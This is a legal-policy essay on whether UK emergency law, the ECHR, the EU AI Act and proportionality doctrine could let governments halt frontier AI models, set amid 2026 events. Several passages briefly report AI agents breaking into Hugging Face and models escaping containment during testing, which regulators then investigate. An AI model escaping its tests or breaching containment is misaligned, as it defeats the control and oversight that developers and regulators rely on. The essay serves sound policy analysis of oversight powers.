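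The human welfare part of the definition fits AI best. It covers only loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An AI-run cyberattack could cause several of these harms at once, for instance by disabling a phone network or cutting off a hospital's electricity. An event can qualify even if it only "may cause" one of these harms, but the damage it threatens must be serious.

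Losing control of an AI system is not on the list, so ministers would have to connect it to a listed harm. Ministers can extend the list with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, but only by naming another supply, system, facility or service whose disruption would count. This would let them add cloud computing, which would help to keep AI services running, but not AI research that moves too fast. The security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, so it would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

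### What ministers must believe and what they may order

The monarch normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be "satisfied" that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and that the need is urgent. The Act does not specify how much evidence this requires. In an ordinary challenge, a British court would ask whether a reasonable minister could have reached that view.

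Ministers can treat emergency regulations as necessary even when they could make the same rule under another law, if that law would be too slow or might not be effective enough. They can also do so if they cannot find out, without serious delay, whether the other law applies. Doubt about whether a statute covers AI could therefore help a British minister to justify using the emergency power, whereas in America it would weaken the president's position.

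The regulations can do nearly anything that Parliament could do. They can prohibit specified activities, let officials give binding directions, and allow the government to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. A minister could use them to close a British data centre or to forbid a company from offering a model in the United Kingdom. They cannot ban strikes, impose military service, change criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act, and the longest prison sentence for disobeying them is three months. The effect of each provision must be "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency it addresses. Courts can strike down the regulations, even those that alter an Act of Parliament.

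Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and if Parliament is away, it must usually return within five days. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after ministers made them. Ministers can then make new ones, but these also need Parliament's approval. In the United States, by contrast, Congress has to overcome a likely veto to end a national emergency.

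### Why ministers did not use the Act against COVID-19

Parliament passed the Act after the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease among farm animals, according to BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a training guide for social workers. Ministers nevertheless did not use it when COVID-19 arrived. They imposed England's lockdowns under a 1984 public-health law, and Parliament passed a separate Coronavirus Act in less than a week.

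Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act. The text does not support this well, because it covers emergencies that are "about to occur", which somebody must have foreseen. A better reason is that ministers already had a workable law from 1984 and Parliament could pass another quickly, so it was harder to argue that emergency regulations were necessary. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, suspected that ministers also wanted to avoid the Act's parliamentary controls. Under the 1984 law, urgent rules could stay in force for 28 days or more before Parliament voted on them, and they did not have to end after 30 days.

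An AI developer could use Rees-Mogg's argument against a government that had warned about AI research automation for months. That government would have had time to ask Parliament for a specific power, and a judge might doubt that its need had suddenly become urgent. No government appears to have made regulations under Part 2 since 2004, so the courts have not had to interpret its conditions.

### Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights

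The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 European states, including the United Kingdom, and is separate from the European Union. Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its obligations, or "derogate", in time of war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it can never derogate from the bans on torture, slavery and retrospective punishment.

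Article 15 allows a state to derogate from Convention rights but does not give anyone a power to act. A minister who wanted to close a data centre would first need authority under British law, and the Convention would then matter only if the closure breached a right it protects. A halt order would mainly affect a developer's property and perhaps its freedom of expression, and the Convention lets states restrict both for good public reasons without a derogation. Ministers would be more likely to need a derogation to detain a developer's staff without trial. Using the Civil Contingencies Act would not avoid the issue, because whoever makes emergency regulations under it must declare them compatible with Convention rights.

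The European Court of Human Rights first interpreted the phrase in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected IRA member, without trial for five months in 1957. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It accepted that Ireland faced one, although most IRA attacks took place across the border in Northern Ireland. The IRA was operating as a secret army from Irish territory, its attacks had increased alarmingly, and intimidation made it hard to convict its members in the ordinary courts.

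In the *Greek case* (1969), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, rejected a government's false claim of emergency. Army officers had seized power in April 1967, claiming that a communist takeover was close. The Commission held that an emergency must be actual or imminent, involve the whole nation and threaten the continued organised life of the community. It must also be so exceptional that the restrictions the Convention normally allows are plainly inadequate. The Commission examined the regime's evidence of strikes, street violence and communist plans, and found no imminent takeover.

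*A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned a danger that had not yet caused an attack in Britain. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them, and the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty. The detainees argued that no emergency was imminent. The Court replied that a state does not have to wait for disaster to strike before acting. It judged the threat mainly on what the government knew in 2001, but noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had since shown the threat to be real.

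British judges had already disagreed about how large the danger had to be. When the House of Lords heard the case in 2004, Lord Hoffmann thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, because its institutions would survive. The European Court rejected this test as too strict. The difference would matter if an AI-assisted attack killed thousands of people but left Parliament, the courts and the police working normally.

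Both courts still ruled against the detention law. It let the government detain only foreigners, although British citizens also posed a terrorist threat, and the European Court found no justification for treating the two groups differently. A government must therefore justify its chosen measure as well as prove the emergency. A government that halted one company's model but left a rival's equally dangerous model online would face a similar objection, though governments generally have more freedom to treat companies differently than to imprison people because of their nationality.

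### The two definitions and the three test cases

The words in bold are the ones on which each answer depends.

| Test case | Civil Contingencies Act | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not an emergency, because it did not threaten **serious damage** in Britain | Not an emergency, because it did not affect the **whole population** |
| GPT-6 Astra | Arguable, if the model **threatens** serious damage despite its safeguards and the need is **urgent** | Probably not an emergency without evidence that a large attack is **imminent** |
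| AI research at Anthropic | Probably not an emergency yet, because no listed harm is clearly **about to occur** | Not an emergency on present evidence, because the danger is neither **actual or imminent** |

The break-in at Hugging Face did not disrupt anything on the Act's list seriously enough to count as an emergency. An attack in November 2026 on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British welfare benefits, came closer. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. The department took services offline as a precaution, but payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. If payments to millions of people had stopped, the attack would have disrupted a "supply of money". Ministers would still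 have had to show that an order against an AI developer was necessary to deal with the attack, which would have been difficult if the attackers were running their own copy of a model.

Under the Act, a situation that threatens serious damage is itself an emergency. A minister could therefore argue that one began when GPT-6 Astra, a model able to attack well-protected systems, became available, even if nobody had yet misused it. OpenAI would again point to its safeguards and add that a risk likely to last for years is not urgent. Intelligence that a hostile group had got past the safeguards and was preparing to attack the power grid would weaken both arguments. It might also satisfy Article 15, since *A and Others* would not require the government to wait for the attack.

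Ministers worried about research at Anthropic could cite Prime Minister Burnham, who warned on 30 November of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the letter that the UK AI Security Institute had sent him the day before would help Anthropic. In it, the Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it was highly uncertain whether systems could ever develop more capable versions of themselves without human involvement, Nation.Cymru reported. A minister who relied on that letter would struggle to explain why an emergency was about to occur, or which of the listed harms it would cause.

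Emergency regulations also apply only in the parts of the United Kingdom that they name, so they could cut off access for British users or close British data centres but could not stop a training run in Texas.

### New powers over data centres and AI developers

Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the UK government can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a provider to suspend or restrict a network or service. The government must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. Like the American power over wire facilities, this power is better suited to cables than to the chips used to train a model.

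The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) contains a much more specific power. The government's policy paper *Power to direct regulated entities* explains that ministers could order regulated organisations to take "necessary and proportionate" action against "imminent or live threats" to national security. These organisations include energy, water, transport and health services, and the Bill adds data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own needs.

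If agents like those in the July incident were attacking British hospitals from a British data centre, ministers might use this power to make the operator disconnect the agents. It is less clear whether they could make the operator stop a training run that was not attacking anyone, because the policy paper justifies the power by citing the danger of cyberattacks on essential services. A companion power to direct regulators has a looser trigger. *Power to direct regulators* refers to threats that put national security at risk, but does not require them to be imminent or live, and it mentions technological developments that could suddenly increase the danger. Ministers could use this power to have Ofcom respond to a growing AI threat, although Ofcom could act only within its own powers.

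In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding a last-resort power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model. He said that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to do so, though the Civil Contingencies Act might already allow a shutdown in a severe enough emergency. The government rejected his amendment on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). That is a fair point about training in other countries, but it does not address the case for stopping a model that is attacking British systems from inside Britain.

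On 12 October the government announced that it would explore strengthening the Bill against AI risks (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the pledges contained no new regulatory power (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, leaving the details to later regulations (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

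Critics see this amendment as a large extension of state power. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. The Bill could cover a developer because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. Even on this reading, the clause would give ministers better evidence about a model but no power to halt it. That evidence could help them show that an emergency existed under the Civil Contingencies Act.

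The Bill does not appear to have become law by late November. A House of Commons Library briefing of 23 November, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues' *Data centres* (2026), still had a section on the government's "proposals for reform" of data-centre resilience. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee asked for a Bill in the next parliamentary session. Until then, a minister who wanted to halt a model would probably have to rely on the untested emergency powers of 2004.

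## Proportionality and precaution in UK and EU law

Emergency regulations in Britain must be "in due proportion" to the emergency. Courts in the UK and the EU apply a fuller version of this limit, called proportionality, to many other measures that restrict a company's rights. EU law also has a precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product before scientists have proved that it is dangerous.

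### Why the order against Bank Mellat failed

In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered everyone in the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 required the order to be proportionate to the risk. The order took effect at once, and the bank lost in two lower courts before it won in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). Lord Reed's judgment contains the standard account of the proportionality test, which has four questions:

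1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the harm to the people it restricts outweigh the importance of the aim, to the extent that the measure will achieve it?

Lord Reed would have upheld the order, but Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* treats the majority as sharing his account of the test.

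Five of the nine justices held that the order was disproportionate. Hindering a nuclear weapons programme was an important aim, but the risk came from international banking in general, and the Treasury could not justify singling out Bank Mellat when comparable banks posed the same risk. Ministers had also given Parliament a different explanation from the one their lawyers gave in court. The four dissenters thought that the Treasury had good reasons for not including every Iranian bank, and that judges should allow it a wide margin of judgment.

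Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, said that the case involved "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). This standard of review is a closer check than asking whether a reasonable minister could have reached the same view, but it is not a standard of evidence.

*Bank Mellat* could have helped Anthropic if a British minister had ordered it to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things. That argument carried little weight under American export-control law, but under *Bank Mellat* the minister would have had to explain what made Fable different or why it made sense to start with it.

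The Treasury also lost, by six votes to three, because it had not given the bank notice and a chance to respond before making the order. Officials can skip this step if consultation would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. But Bank Mellat could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it, so a warning would not have made the order less effective. Officials would have a stronger case for skipping consultation if a developer might respond to a warning by copying its model abroad.

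### Three orders against one developer

Suppose tests suggest that a developer's released model can help people attack power grids, and officials expect the developer's next model, now in training, to be better at this. Suppose also that a statute lets the government pause the training run for 30 days, withdraw the released model, or take control of the company. Each order would interfere with the developer's property, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so a British court would ask all four questions of the proportionality test.

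Protecting the electricity supply is important enough to justify any of the three orders. The developer could contest the aim only by showing that officials really wanted something else, such as better terms in a government contract.

Withdrawal has the closest connection to the aim if the model runs only on the developer's servers. If people have already downloaded the weights, their copies will keep working. A 30-day pause does little to further the aim unless officials use the time, such as by testing a saved copy of the partly trained model. Taking control of the company does not by itself affect a model, so officials would have to show that the managers were the obstacle, perhaps because they had ignored earlier orders.

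Most of the argument would probably be about whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. A developer facing a pause could offer to let officials test a saved copy of the model while training continued. The government would struggle to refuse unless continuing the run was dangerous, for instance because the model had already tried to break out of its training environment. A developer facing an order to withdraw a model would point to its safeguards, or offer to restrict the dangerous functions to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Officials need not accept an alternative that protects the public much less well, so proof that attackers were getting past the safeguards would strengthen their case considerably. A takeover would usually fail this test, because a government that could pause training and withdraw models would have to explain why those powers were not enough.

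The final question is whether the good an order achieves justifies the harm it does. A 30-day pause delays the developer by a month, but the developer keeps its model and its customers. Withdrawing the model also harms the customers, some of whom may be using it to repair flaws in the power grid. If four rival models offer attackers the same help, withdrawing one may achieve little, however terrible an attack would be. A takeover harms the owners most. The European Court of Human Rights normally considers it disproportionate for a state to take property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value.

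### Acting before proof

Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it, that the resistance would spread to people, and that a related medicine would then stop working in hospitals. Nobody had proved that this was happening. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin even though the EU's scientific advisers had concluded in 1998 that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

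Pfizer sued, alleging that the Council had assessed the risk badly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to UNEP (2002). In *Pfizer v. Council* (2002), the court held that officials do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" (quoted in *Precautionary principle*, a study of the court's rulings). They must first assess scientifically how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. They can then make a political decision about how much risk the public should accept.

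The Council could depart from its advisers' conclusion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. It relied on other findings in their opinion and on reports from other expert bodies. The court also found the ban proportionate, partly because farmers could raise animals without the additive. On the same day it upheld a ban on a second antibiotic, made by Alpharma, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

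*Pfizer* would help a government most in the capability case. OpenAI's tests of Astra are a scientific assessment of what the model can do, although officials would still have to estimate how likely an attack is with the safeguards on. In the trend case, a ban would need some estimate of how likely the research is to end in catastrophe, and METR's measurement of the research's speed does not provide one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the danger was no longer hypothetical, but officials would have to assess the chance of another break-in under the controls OpenAI has since introduced.

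EU courts have applied the precautionary principle to public health, safety and the environment, so both sides could cite *Pfizer* in a dispute over an AI model. The UK version is narrower because the Environment Act 2021 made precaution a principle of environmental policy.

### The enforcement ladder in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety, security and society, so the Commission does not have to wait for harm to occur.

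| Step | What must be the case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A panel of scientists has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it qualifies as a systemic-risk model | The Commission may use its powers to assess the matter |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is "necessary" to assess whether the company is complying | The company must supply documents and answers |
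| Evaluation (Article 92) | The company's information is "insufficient" to assess compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or outside experts test the model |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | The evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | The Commission asks the company to reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | The company must limit or end the model's availability |

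The panel can raise an alert on the same loose standard that lets police stop someone in the street. But a "concrete identifiable risk" is more than a general worry that AI research is moving too fast, and the European Commission's text of *Article 90* requires an alert to set out the facts and reasons behind it. The AI Office can also ask a company questions without an alert or any suspicion of wrongdoing. Under *Article 91*, it must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for misleading answers. For an evaluation, *Article 92* also requires it to consult the Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and must give its reasons.

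No court has yet interpreted "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" means that the evaluation must have produced evidence, while "concern" suggests that the Commission need not find the risk more likely than not to exist. Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies this phrase only to mitigation measures. A recall must be "necessary and appropriate", but the article does not expressly require an evaluation first.

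The Commission could therefore argue that it needs less evidence to recall a model than to demand better safeguards. Proportionality is a good reason to doubt that a court would accept this strange result. The judges would ask why mitigation was not enough, and the Commission would have trouble answering without an evaluation.

The AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with a company, and if the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Under Article 94 of the Act, companies have the same procedural rights as under the EU's general rules on unsafe products. The Commission must tell the company the exact grounds for a measure and normally give it at least ten working days to reply, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can also ask the General Court to annul the measure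 and to suspend it in the meantime.

Under the Act, the Commission "may request" even a recall. The request has force because the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum fine for general-purpose AI providers as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

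The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

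On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which should make it less dependent on developers' results (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*).

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about models that had escaped from their tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The scientific panel helped write the questions. The questions covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU,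 and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

In an open letter, some campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also ask the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of any model or requested a measure under Article 93.

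### Training and purely internal use

The Commission can use all of these powers on GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI offers it in the EU. The powers are much harder to apply to unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

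These exclusions could defeat the Commission's case over the incident because the main model was unreleased. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The Commission could argue that Article 2 does not exempt testing in "real world conditions", which the agents did reach. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and the break-in was unplanned.

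The Commission has a better argument about models that a developer intends to release. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. On 1 December 2026 Virkkunen said that companies may not continue developing a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains a similar commitment. A developer could answer that neither the guidelines nor the code can override the definition in the Act, and no court has settled the point.

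Even if the Act's duties begin during training, the Commission could not use its recall power to pause a training run, because a company cannot withdraw a model it has never put on the market. The Commission would have to describe the pause as a "mitigation measure", and it would need both an evaluation and a serious and substantiated concern before the run finished.

The AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. According to the Act's preamble, a developer's own model does not count as being on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that Claude's work on Anthropic's AI research is essential to the products the company sells. Anthropic could answer that only work needed to serve today's customers, such as screening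 their requests, is essential, and that research on future models is not. Both readings are plausible, and the Commission's would treat nearly all research at a company that sells AI as essential.

The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies for long periods. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists "internal-only models" among the things the evaluators might examine. If companies agreed to let evaluators examine these models, the Commission would have better evidence in the trend case, but it would still have no clear power to slow the research.

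### The National Security and Investment Act 2021

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or change business deals that endanger national security. A minister can call in a deal for review if they reasonably suspect that it may create such a risk. To make a final order, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the deal has created such a risk or would create one, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

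This standard is easier to meet than it sounds because it applies to the existence of a risk, not to the harm. The orders can still be severe. A minister can require a company to do or stop doing particular things, or appoint someone to supervise it. In 2022 the government ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian shareholders under sanctions, to sell a British broadband business. LetterOne argued that the forced sale was disproportionate, but the High Court rejected its challenge in 2024. The Act also covers assets such as designs, algorithms and software, so ministers can intervene even when no organisation is being acquired. In 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company.

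Every order depends on a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. A developer that trains a model on its own computers already controls the company and the computers, and it creates the model rather than acquiring it. The minister therefore has nothing to call in, however strong the evidence that the model will be dangerous. The minister also cannot call in Google's purchase of DeepMind, Britain's best-known frontier developer, because it took place in 2014 and the Act reaches back only to deals completed since November 2020.

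A minister could look for a deal connected with the training run. If a developer leased a British data centre for it, the lease might count as gaining control of an asset. But the risk has to arise from the deal itself, and a developer with enough chips elsewhere could say it would train the same model without the lease. That answer would be less convincing if the developer could not get the same computing capacity anywhere else. The sale of a finished model's weights to a hostile buyer would be a much clearer trigger event, but it could happen only after training.

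## Democratic justification and the ratchet effect

Many lawyers and political theorists think emergency powers should be hard to use. They usually argue that a government owes people reasons when it coerces them, and that in an emergency, officials act before legislatures, courts and the public can examine those reasons. Powers taken in an emergency also tend to outlast it, which economists call the ratchet effect. If so, lawmakers should make the trigger demanding, so that officials use emergency powers rarely and only on strong evidence.

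### Reasons that the public can examine

In 1994, as South Africa was replacing apartheid, the lawyer Etienne Mureinik wrote that the new constitution should create a "culture of justification", in which officials must defend every use of power. His principle supports publishing the evidence more directly than it supports requiring strong evidence, because the public can examine evidence, and reject it if it is weak, only when it is published. The Commerce Department never published its evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, so a stricter standard of evidence would not have helped anyone outside the government to judge the order.

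The principle also applies to inaction. A frontier developer can expose people to risks they never agreed to and cannot assess, because many test results are private. A government that lets a dangerous training run continue when it could stop it has also made a decision that affects those people. Defenders of high thresholds can answer that only the state can imprison people for disobeying it, which is a good reason to ask more of the state than of a company. But the people exposed to the risk still deserve an explanation.

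Published reasons help outsiders spot a weak case. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy production. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that the administration was meanwhile trying to block wind power, and that its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity. Anyone could see the contradiction, but the president extended the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

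### What officials bypass

Governments have emergency powers because existing law may be inadequate and changing it may take too long, as Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* explains. These powers are therefore meant to let officials bypass the usual procedure, but how much they bypass depends on the statute. British emergency regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, whereas an American president can renew a national emergency every year alone.

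Some American statutes leave courts very little to check. The Defense Production Act lets the president waive limits on his power to direct investment in industry, provided only that he has declared a national emergency. Diamond reports that President Trump used his energy emergency to do this, and argues that a court reviewing such a waiver may have no legal test to apply. But courts have not always deferred. When the administration tried to halt construction of offshore wind farms, citing national security, five courts blocked it.

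In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule argue that democratic failure is no more likely in an emergency than at other times, and that judges are worse placed to correct it then. The June order gives their first claim some support, because Commerce used a permanent export-control law and did not have to declare an emergency. If a legislature put strict conditions only on powers labelled "emergency", those conditions would not cover laws like that one.

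### How powers might ratchet upwards

The economist Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He described five stages of a crisis, in which government starts at its normal size, expands quickly, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks as it passes, and settles at a new normal size, larger than it would have been without the crisis. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs said that government shrinks after the threat passes, "but not all the way".

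Higgs argues that people demand action in a crisis, and that governments often respond with direct controls, such as conscription and price limits, whose costs are less visible than taxes. In his account, the crisis leaves behind agencies, laws and court rulings that later officials can use, and it changes what people believe government should do. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre at George Mason University, Higgs did not think a crisis could produce lasting growth in government without this change in ideology. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War.

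American sanctions law has a similar history. In 1917 Congress gave the president control over financial dealings in wartime. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Roosevelt relied on that law to close every bank. Congress approved his action three days later and extended the power to peacetime emergencies. In 1977 it moved the peacetime power into IEEPA, the present sanctions law. Congress meant IEEPA to restrain presidents, but they still came to use the former wartime power routinely.

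### The objection from Posner and Vermeule

Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that the ratchet theory does not convincingly explain why voters and legislators who can expand a power when they are frightened could not reduce it when they are calm. They also question whether a lasting increase would be bad, since the government may have had too little power before the crisis. Finally, they discuss the opposite possibility, a "libertarian ratchet" in which civil liberties expand and never shrink back.

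Inertia could be part of the missing mechanism. This September, President Trump again renewed the national emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that nobody had designed the accompanying sanctions to be permanent. Officials kept renewing them because a lapse was unthinkable and redesigning them was difficult.

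Inertia cannot explain why many emergency powers ended. The British Parliament gave most of its Coronavirus Act a two-year limit, and most of those powers expired in March 2022. In the United States, Congress ended the national emergency over COVID-19 in April 2023. Higgs could reply that he claimed only that government ends up larger than it would otherwise have been, not that every power survives. The claim about size is hard to test, because nobody can observe how large government would have been without the emergency.

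Vermeule (2008) adds that a president who gains power in an emergency has gained too much only if rational legislators would have granted less. This is a fair test, but legislators who disagree about the danger from AI would also disagree about how much power it is rational to grant.

### What the evidence shows

The best-known statistical study of emergency powers is Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if, for example, 4 in 100 democracies would ordinarily erode in a given period, 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

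A correlation like this does not show that emergency powers caused the decline. Wars and insurrections lead governments to declare emergencies and can damage democracy by themselves. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Researchers can adjust for the causes they can measure, but a leader's intentions are hard to measure. The study also concerns nationwide emergencies, whereas an order to stop training one model would not let a government postpone elections or arrest its opponents.

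National emergencies in the United States often last for years. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Going by its notes on each one, about 47 were still in force, and more than half of those had lasted over 11 years. The oldest, over Iran, dated from November 1979. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* reports that President Trump declared at least one more in August, to keep foreign equipment that could enable sabotage or cyberattacks out of the power grid.

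These figures are weaker evidence for a general ratchet than they appear. Of the 24 emergencies that had lasted more than 11 years, 22 involved IEEPA, and most of those support sanctions against foreign governments, armed groups or criminals. Emergencies that do not involve IEEPA have often been brief. The one President Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lasted eight weeks.

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers outside IEEPA before 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Diamond reports that Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside IEEPA in the first year of his second term as any of his recent predecessors issued in their entire time in office. Diamond's count includes only orders containing the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so it misses some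 uses of emergency power, and it doesn't measure how much each order did.

The National Emergencies Act changed little between 2018 and 2019, but the president became more willing to use it. This differs from a ratchet, in which each crisis adds a little more power. The example suggests judging any power in a new AI law by what the least restrained future president could do with it, even if the first president to hold it behaves well.

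### How "national defense" grew

The Defense Production Act fits the ratchet theory better in one respect, because its scope has grown. In 1950 the Act defined "national defense" as the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense, along with military aid to allies. Congress added space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Presidents also found new uses for the Act. *Economic Security Is National Security*, published in American Affairs, describes how an Act rarely used outside the Defense Department for decades became a common tool under Presidents Trump and Biden, who applied it to vaccines and baby formula, among other things.

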